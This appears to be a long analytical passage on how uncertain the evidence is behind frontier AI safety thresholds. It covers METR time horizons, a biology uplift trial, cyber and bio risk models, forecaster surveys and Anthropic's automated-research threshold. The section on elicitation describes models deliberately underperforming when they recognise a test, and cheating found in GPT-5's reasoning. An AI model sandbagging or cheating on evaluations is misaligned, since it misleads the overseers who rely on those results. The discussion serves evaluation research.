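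Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the number literally. The upper end of the interval is more than 12 times the lower end, a gap of about two years of progress, since time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. If a policy set a threshold at 40 hours, a full working week, this result could not show whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

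The interval is so wide because few of the tasks were hard enough for the model to fail. Suppose a model succeeds on 16 of 20 runs at tasks lasting 16 hours, the longest available, and the slope β is 0.6. The curve then reaches 50% beyond the data, at about 79 hours. Two more successes would move the estimate to about 200 hours. With the original 16 successes and a β of 1, the estimate would be 42 hours. Without longer tasks to constrain the curve, small changes in the data or the slope change the estimate greatly. The lower end of the interval is less uncertain because the model reliably succeeds on shorter tasks.

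Adding longer tasks narrows the interval. In January, METR (2026) reported expanding its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human completion times. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, and in a March note METR (2026) said that no task was longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

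Saturation is a particular problem for thresholds because it affects the most capable models, which are closest to crossing them. It also favours the developer if the rule uses the lower end of the interval. Before anyone sets a threshold of 40 hours, testers need a good number of tasks much longer than 40 hours. Otherwise, the interval will widen as models approach the threshold.

METR's interval accounts for uncertainty from the selection of tasks but treats the human completion times as exact. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR typically timed about four human attempts per task, and that an expert supplied 29% of the times because measurements were missing or invalid. A blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), included the uncertainty in these times in the calculation, which widened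 the intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The rate of progress is easier to measure than any one model's level, because errors in the human times affect all models in much the same way and partly cancel out when testers compare models. In another January note, METR (2026) said that the error bars on such comparisons are a bit smaller, though still too large to separate a model 10% above the previous best from one 20% above it. Thresholds on how much faster AI is improving, such as those several companies have for AI research, may suit this evidence better than thresholds on a fixed number of hours.

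Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor does not always mean the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For longer tasks, difficulty rises almost regularly with length, so this matters less for current frontier models than for the early part of the trend. All these figures are for software tasks. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually, a gap wider than any uncertainty interval around the software result.

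### A trial with 153 novices

Measuring uplift, the improvement in a person's chance of completing a harmful task, requires a trial in which some people have the model and others do not. Simulated networks and software tasks do not measure it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, which is close to OpenAI's baseline of the tools available in 2021.

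Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and got no instructions for the tasks. The main measure of success was completing three of the tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

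Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, multiplying it by about 2.6, or anything in between. "No significant difference" accurately describes this result, but a reader could easily take it to mean that AI made no difference.

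The uplift that the trial can rule out depends on whether a threshold measures it as a ratio or in percentage points, which few company thresholds specify. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. That is a ratio of about 2.1, which lies inside the interval, so the trial cannot exclude the relative benefit it was designed to detect. The planned absolute increase was almost 22 percentage points, whereas the same counts give an interval from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 7. The trial therefore makes a large absolute increase unlikely for these people and models, but a doubling from a low starting point remains quite possible.

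The trial had little power to detect an effect because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only 36% of the time. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% 80% of the time would take roughly 640 people, about four times as many as took part. A trial of that size, with eight weeks of laboratory work for each person, would be slow and expensive, and newer models would probably be out before it ended.

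Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at least a little. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but a decision rule can still use it. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% probability that AI at least doubles success. A company whose threshold was a doubling should then add safeguards if it considers a missed crossing more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. If the threshold were a tripling, the probability would be around 1%, and the company would have to consider a missed crossing many more times as bad as a false alarm to justify adding safeguards.

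The AI group also made more partial progress. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the gap was larger among people who attended nearly every session (80% and 63%). These results make some benefit likely, but they are weaker evidence of danger because almost nobody got past the final steps.

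Measuring a different outcome can make a small trial more informative. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight hours to make a machine-learning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Speed varies from person to person, so every participant adds information, whereas 144 of the 153 people in the biology trial count only as failures. But comparing two models shows only how much more the newer one helps than the older. Testing whether the newer model crossed a threshold defined against a world without such models would still require a group without AI.

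### Weak elicitation, token budgets and recognised tests

All the intervals so far show how much results would vary if the same testers repeated the same procedure. They do not account for the possibility that the procedure may have failed to draw out what the model can do, which testers call elicitation. When elicitation is weak, every run underestimates the model's capabilities, so adding runs narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

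The effect of the token budget is the easiest to measure. Anterola and colleagues cite research showing that performance on the network attack improves steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens, by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. Suppose a model's success rate is 20% at the lower budget and rises by the full 59%, to about 32%, at the higher one. Five hundred runs at the lower budget would give an interval of roughly 17% to 24%, which excludes the same model's 32% success rate at the higher budget.

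Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the budget at 100 million tokens. This makes the threshold easier to enforce, because two laboratories can run the same test and compare results. But an attacker can buy more tokens, so the result isn't an upper limit on what an attacker could do. Testers could run the model at two or three budgets and publish the trend in its success rate. A threshold could then refer to the estimated success rate at a budget that a serious attacker could plausibly afford. The further that budget is above the ones tested, the more the estimate depends on the trend continuing.

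Elicitation is harder to control when people are part of the test. In the biology trial, some people in the AI group barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image for analysis, although much laboratory work involves judging things by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Heavier users did no better at cell culture, which suggests that more use alone would not have changed the result. However, the four-hour introduction may not have taught people to use the models well. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial measured how average novices performed, but a weapons threshold mostly concerns the few people who are unusually persistent or skilled at using AI.

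The trial also has a bias in the opposite direction. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project. Someone acting alone would have none of these advantages, so success rates outside the laboratory would probably be lower with or without AI. The trial does not show whether AI would help more or less with the parts that were left out.

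The hardest error to rule out is deliberate underperformance by a model that recognises it is being tested. Repeating the test would not reveal this, because the model could hold back every time, so testers have to look for other signs. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning before the model's release, and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The same review found many cases of cheating, which would make a model look more capable than it is if nobody corrected the scores. METR's confidence also depended partly on OpenAI's own answers to a checklist about whether the results might be misleading.

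"Unlikely" is a judgement about a single model, and testers cannot calculate it from a number of runs. It still limits how much confidence they can place in a statistical interval. If they see a 10% chance that the model was holding back, and its true rate would in that case lie above the interval, they should have only about 86% confidence in a nominal 95% interval (0.9 × 0.95). Nearly all the added doubt is about whether the true rate is higher, and therefore more dangerous, than the interval indicates. A wider symmetrical range would misrepresent that doubt, so testers would do better to publish the sampling interval and state separately how likely they think it is that the model can do more than it showed.

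Testers can roughly estimate some of this error by having several teams test the same model independently. If five teams each made 50 runs and their success rates ranged from 10% to 40%, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the spread, and most of it would reflect differences in skill and set-up. The highest rate would then be a better guide to the danger than the average, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Even the best team could miss a technique that someone discovers after release.

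## Probability estimates from experts and risk models

Capability tests measure what a model can do, but a risk threshold also requires an estimate of how likely the model is to cause harm. Since 2024, researchers have published several such estimates for biological and cyber attacks. These estimates can help a company decide where to set a capability threshold, but they are too uncertain to determine whether a model is safe to release. In one survey, the middle half of forecasters' estimates spanned up to a factor of 200.

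### Informing a decision without determining it

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled kind because they limit harm directly. A company can measure biological and cyber risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and apply the same limit to both. Capability thresholds chosen without risk estimates may allow far more danger in one area than in another. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

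Their main reservation is that the estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know how people use their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers. A company that has to stay below a limit also has a reason to estimate low, and this is easy because the process is subjective. As one remedy, they suggest having separate assessors estimate separate stages of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to bias the overall estimate.

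Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company would choose an acceptable level of risk, model how particular capabilities lead to harm, and use the result as one consideration in setting its capability thresholds. It could also compare a risk estimate directly with the acceptable level. Exceeding that level might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically blocking the release. The estimates would carry more weight as they became more reliable.

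There are many more risk estimates now than in 2024, but companies still rely on capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that companies often leave out the safety margins that the EU's Code of Practice requires, and warns that numerical risk scores can create a false sense of precision. There is little evidence that risk estimates have become more accurate, and the case for letting them determine decisions depends on that improvement.

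### How a risk model works

Most quantitative risk models multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

In their cyber model, Anterola and colleagues assume that criminals make 50,000 ransomware attacks on large organisations each year, that half succeed, and that each success costs $4 million, for a total of $100 billion a year. They assume that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts with a 60% success rate, which was Mythos Preview's completion rate in the simulated network attack. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

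A more careful model gives each input a distribution instead of a single value. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results is the uncertainty range. If each of three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of about seven, provided the errors are independent and roughly lognormal (following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). If all three errors were in the same direction, the factor would be 27.

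*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a simulation to estimate the risk that an individual or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The six inputs are the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could make a virus, their chance of getting past practical obstacles and the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Without further help from AI, the estimated annual probability of such an epidemic is 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%.

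Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory trial, and also helps them plan an attack. The probability rises to about 1%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. A trial could test whether AI provides this much help, so this level of help could serve as a capability threshold based on a risk estimate, as Koessler and colleagues recommended. Righetti values the added deaths at about $100 billion a year and argues that this would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework. But total expected deaths in this scenario range from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, or about $10 billion to $2.7 trillion at Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life.

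The inputs also reinforce one another. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to attack rises to one person in a million, but they exceed 100,000 if both rise. A laboratory trial measures skill but not willingness, so it would understate the danger if easier methods led more people to try.

### Which conclusions survive a tenfold range

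Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause a total of $67.9 billion of extra harm a year across ten types of cybercrime. All their figures scale with the $500 billion estimate of existing cybercrime losses. The table shows how the extra harm changes across the tenfold range around that estimate.

| Who can use the model | Losses of $100 billion | Losses of $500 billion | Losses of $1 trillion |
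|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

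They compare these figures with $1 billion, the amount in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The comparison is imprecise because the law refers to damage from a single incident, while the model adds up damage from a year of mostly small crimes. The estimated damage from public access exceeds $1 billion at every point in the range, so that conclusion doesn't depend on which estimate of existing losses is right.

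The result for vetted users is much weaker. It stays below $1 billion across the range, but it depends on guesses in the paper about how many attackers would get through the vetting. If twice as much of the risk got through, the top of the range would be about $1.3 billion. The model can't provide a precise target for safeguards either. To bring the figure below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to 1.5% of its level under public access on the central estimate, but the required level varies from 0.7% to 7% across the range.

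Even the conclusion about public access has been tested against only one uncertain input at a time. The extra harm stays far above $1 billion if existing losses are $100 billion, if defenders' use of AI cancels all the extra low-skill crime, or if the added attacks on large organisations succeed 8.4% of the time instead of 60%. The 8.4% is the paper's own alternative estimate, calculated by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack. All three changes together reduce the extra harm to about $0.55 billion. That combination may be unlikely, but showing how unlikely would take a full simulation, which Anterola and colleagues leave for later work.

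The estimated harm from a model with no completions in the network test is still $49.9 billion, because most of it comes from phishing and other simple crimes. The $1 billion limit would therefore rule out public access to models that the paper's capability threshold, a first completion, would allow. Either the limit is too strict for this purpose or the assumptions about simple crime are too pessimistic. Anterola and colleagues say that their capability threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures, which is sensible, but it means that they didn't use the risk model to set the threshold.

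### Where the inputs come from

When there are no data for an input, modellers usually ask experts. SaferAI researchers have developed a method for this, which Anterola and colleagues partly follow. Modellers break a scenario into steps, estimate the risk without AI, and then use test scores to help estimate how much AI changes each step. Each input gets a low, central and high value, and a simulation combines them.

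*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that the method has produced nine cyber risk models. According to Anterola and colleagues, a panel of human experts checked the estimates of AI's effect in only one of these models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own.

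Estimates made for one scenario may not fit another. Anterola and colleagues get the 8.4% success rate by applying SaferAI's figures for that ransomware scenario to the takeover of a corporate network, where different stages are the hardest. This rate is about a seventh of the 60% from the network test. The test may overstate success because it gives the model a fixed way into the network, while SaferAI's estimates may reflect the wrong obstacles. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve the discrepancy.

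Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can also underestimate risk when the same attackers tend to succeed at every stage. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each of two stages, while the rest have a 10% chance. The average chance is 50% at each stage, so multiplying gives 25%. But 41% of attackers pass both stages, because those who pass the first are mostly skilled.

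A Bayesian network is a diagram of connected variables, each with probabilities that depend on the variables leading into it. An analyst can update the whole network when new evidence arrives. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using these networks to combine test results with evidence about attackers and defences, and illustrate the idea with phishing. They argue that thresholds should be quantitative even when the evidence is uncertain, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one, but they do not propose a specific threshold. A network would make the assumptions easier to inspect and revise, but someone still has to supply the probabilities, often by judgement.

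### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people for the probability of a catastrophe. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

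The experts thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept model weights private and protected their models against attempts to bypass the safeguards, and if companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts might not put the risk at 1.5% now, because they gave that estimate in response to a hypothetical question, and some might decide that a test that AI passed so early was a weaker sign of danger than they had assumed.

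A later survey shows how widely individual forecasters disagree. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or less and another quarter 1% or more. The definition includes laboratory accidents, so these estimates don't cover AI-enabled attacks alone.

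The same people also predicted the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, a rare check on their judgement. Their median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. These groups were small, so chance could explain some of the gap between them.

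Forecasters expected AI to pass a written virology test later than it did, and they overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a regulator can't correct them by scaling every forecast up or down.

The 15 people who predicted the trial's results best still disagreed about the probability of an outbreak. Their median forecast was 0.18%, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%. Of the 65 people who forecast again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their forecasts also moved closer together, but participants had seen one another's forecasts by then, so the narrower spread may partly reflect conformity.

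These forecasts can still help set a capability threshold. When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a future trial where 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median outbreak forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A company that wanted to keep this risk below 0.5% could therefore set its threshold somewhat below a fivefold uplift.

The central estimates look more consistent than the individual answers, but they are not independent. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave a median baseline of 0.1%, close to Righetti's 0.15%, but they had first read a draft explaining Righetti's reasoning. Righetti also co-wrote the 2025 survey.

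### One range, several single numbers

Suppose an analyst reports that the annual probability of some catastrophe has a median of 0.1% and a 95th percentile of 2%, and that the uncertainty is lognormal. The limit is 0.3% a year. The mean of a lognormal distribution is

mean = median × exp(σ²/2),

where σ measures the spread on a logarithmic scale. Here σ is ln(2/0.1)/1.645, or about 1.82, so the mean is about 0.52%.

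| Number taken from the range | Value | Against a limit of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.005% | Passes |
| Median | 0.1% | Passes |
| Mean | 0.52% | Fails |
| 95th percentile | 2% | Fails |

The median and the mean are both reasonable summaries, but one meets the threshold and the other does not. If a policy specifies only that "the estimated risk must be below 0.3%", the company can choose between them after seeing the result.

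The mean is a better choice than the median for a limit on the probability of a catastrophe. If 1,000 separate activities had true risks spread out in this way, about five would cause a catastrophe each year, as the mean implies, whereas the median implies only one. The median doesn't reflect how high the risks in the upper half of the range are, and most of the danger lies there.

The mean depends heavily on the upper tail, the part of the range that people know least about. In this example, the top 5% of the distribution contributes 57% of the mean. If the analyst lowered the 95th percentile from 2% to 1% and left the median alone, the mean would fall to 0.27% and the activity would pass. Little evidence could show whether 1% or 2% was right, so a company could get the result it wanted by making a small change that outsiders would find hard to challenge. A rule based on the mean therefore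 needs an independent check on the upper tail.

The same issue affects the published estimates. If Righetti's baseline range is roughly lognormal, its median of 0.15% corresponds to a mean of about 0.35%, which would exceed a 0.3% limit. Righetti's central figure of 2,000 expected deaths a year is also a median, and the corresponding mean would be about 8,000. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the quartiles alone imply that the mean answer was at least 0.32%, and a few very high answers could have made it much higher. The case for using the median is stronger when the numbers come from different people, because it prevents one extreme respondent from determining the result.

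### When nobody can list what might go wrong

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, object that probabilities lose much of their meaning when analysts can't list the possible outcomes. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and can count cases, whereas some of the worst harms from frontier AI may be ones that nobody has imagined. The paper also warns against assuming that the worst past event is the worst possible one.

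This objection applies to every estimate above. Righetti's range covers lone attackers who start epidemics, and the cyber model covers ten kinds of crime. Neither includes dangers its designers did not think of, and running more simulations would not add them. Even if a model were right about every scenario it included, its total would be only a minimum for the overall risk. A total below the limit would therefore not show that the overall risk was acceptable, though a total above it would still be a reason to act.

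Carpenter and colleagues still favor estimating risk. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that independent insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, with both groups repeating the process as they learn more. They model this on an American exercise in which insurers mainly estimate what they would lose if a radioactive car bomb went off in Atlanta. That exercise offers little help with estimating the probability, which is harder. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

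Koessler and colleagues point out that companies necessarily accept some level of risk when they release a model, whether or not they state it. Suppose a release would bring $1 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Comparing only expected costs and benefits, the release makes sense only if it adds less than 0.1% to the probability of that catastrophe. A company that releases the model but refuses to estimate this added probability, calling it unknowable, is still acting as though it were below 0.1%.

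This reply shows that a decision implies a limit on the risk, but not that anyone knows the true figure. Someone who would rather guard against the worst case than use expected-value reasoning for catastrophes could also reject the comparison. The reply justifies asking companies what probability of catastrophe they would accept and why they believe they are below it, but not treating a calculated risk of 0.08% as proof that a model meets a 0.1% limit.

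## Decisions AI companies have made close to their own thresholds

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards without concluding that a model had crossed a threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic was similarly unsure about its threshold for automated AI research, but treated it as not met. In its private risk report, Anthropic called it plausible that AI had doubled the pace of its research, while in the public version it put the effect below a factor of two. Three months later, it declared the threshold met. A rule that applied at a stated probability of crossing the threshold would probably have taken effect sooner, but Anthropic would still have had to decide how to measure the pace, and outsiders still could not have checked the answer.

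### Safeguards added on doubt in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, than it had used for any earlier model. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, said the company had not determined whether the model had definitively crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could no longer clearly rule this out. Part of the evidence was a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and people with only the internet scored 25%. Scoring 2.5 times as high is a substantial gain, but it doesn't prove that the model could help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to apply the stricter safeguards when it couldn't rule out that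 a model needed them.

The decision was cautious, but about a week earlier Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. A company close to a threshold can change what it must do after crossing, as well as decide whether to report that it has crossed.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February, it had described its models as "on the cusp" of providing such help. OpenAI based the July decision on a trend across several tests.

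Google DeepMind's framework pairs each critical capability level with a lower "alert threshold" on easier tests. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company added precautions while it continued its evaluation. The alert threshold works as a guard band, because it lets the company act early without announcing that a model has reached the critical level.

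None of these decisions came with a probability. "We cannot rule it out" could mean a 5% or a 60% chance of a crossing. At 5%, the cost-ratio rule supports acting only if a missed crossing is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That condition is easy to accept for biological weapons when the safeguards already exist and mostly affect a narrow set of requests. Anthropic's list of these safeguards includes classifiers that screen for dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users, bug bounties and security controls. For automated AI research, Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations include security against the best-resourced attackers. A false alarm about automated research could therefore be much more expensive, so the same doubt is a weaker reason to act.

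### Anthropic's clause on doubling

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has two triggers, the full replacement of its research staff and a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second became important in 2026. Under Anthropic's policy, it is met when the company can "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".

The doubled rate must be twice as fast as each of two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to AI research, and the fastest rate it has observed under those conditions over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff, more compute or general productivity, caused a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

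Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

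*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers would have to speed up by even more than that, because discovering better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the speed-up in labour, so tripling it requires researchers to work nine times as fast. If they worked only twice as fast, algorithms would improve 1.4 times as fast and overall progress, in Anthropic's example, would be only about 1.2 times as fast, well short of the threshold.

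The clause gives no confidence level for the doubling. "Plausible" applies only to its cause, so it is unclear whether a 40% chance of a doubled rate is enough. The clause also gives no time horizon for "expect". A company that foresees a doubling in three years could read the threshold as already met, while another might count only the next few months. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet give much detail about which evaluations will determine whether a threshold has been passed. It adds that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

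### The February survey

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticized the number of people surveyed, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer choices. METR's own research had also shown that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

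The miscounted answer probably matters least. If every other answer to that question was negative, the correct count would be none out of 15 instead of none out of 16, and the upper end of the 95% interval would rise from 21% to 22%. But even a perfect interval from a larger survey would only describe how many employees hold an opinion, and the opinion could be wrong.

METR also objected that the argument did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. But it agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research in a major field and nobody had publicly reported that it had. The conclusion held because Opus 4.6 was still far from full automation, but such weak evidence would be of little use for a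 model closer to a threshold.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By summer, Anthropic was much closer to its threshold. In its August report, the company said Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It also said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". The report covered events only up to 15 July, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, could have requested an external review but had not done so.

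Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 11 days of progress at the old rate, which is too small for any available measurement to detect.

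The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess. If the estimate was below two and more likely too high than too low, the true figure had a less than 50% chance of exceeding two. But the sentence would leave readers more certain than Anthropic was, so it fails the test of honesty used here. Publishing "just under 2, and plausibly above it" would have avoided the problem without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

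METR reviewed this part of the report as well, with access to the private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible, because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the danger becomes serious. So the company's best defence of its August position, that the risk was low, doesn't settle whether it had crossed the threshold.

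Anthropic's older policy would probably have led to a different decision. Version 2.2 required the company to show that its models were sufficiently far from the threshold, and Anthropic could hardly have done so with a central estimate just below two. Version 3.4 has no such requirement, and Anthropic resolved the doubt in its own favour.

### What METR measured

METR published its own estimate of the acceleration on the same day as its review. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to test those models.

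The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score has grown since October 2025 with how fast it grew from March 2024 to October 2025. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces the estimate from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, to roughly 1.7 in a system card for a Haiku model, and then to 1.9 once METR included recent internal models, which the public can't use. The internal models also made it much less likely that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace, an explanation that was still arguable from public models alone.

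The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa points out. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied the analysis, including its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so there is little statistical reason to prefer one of them.

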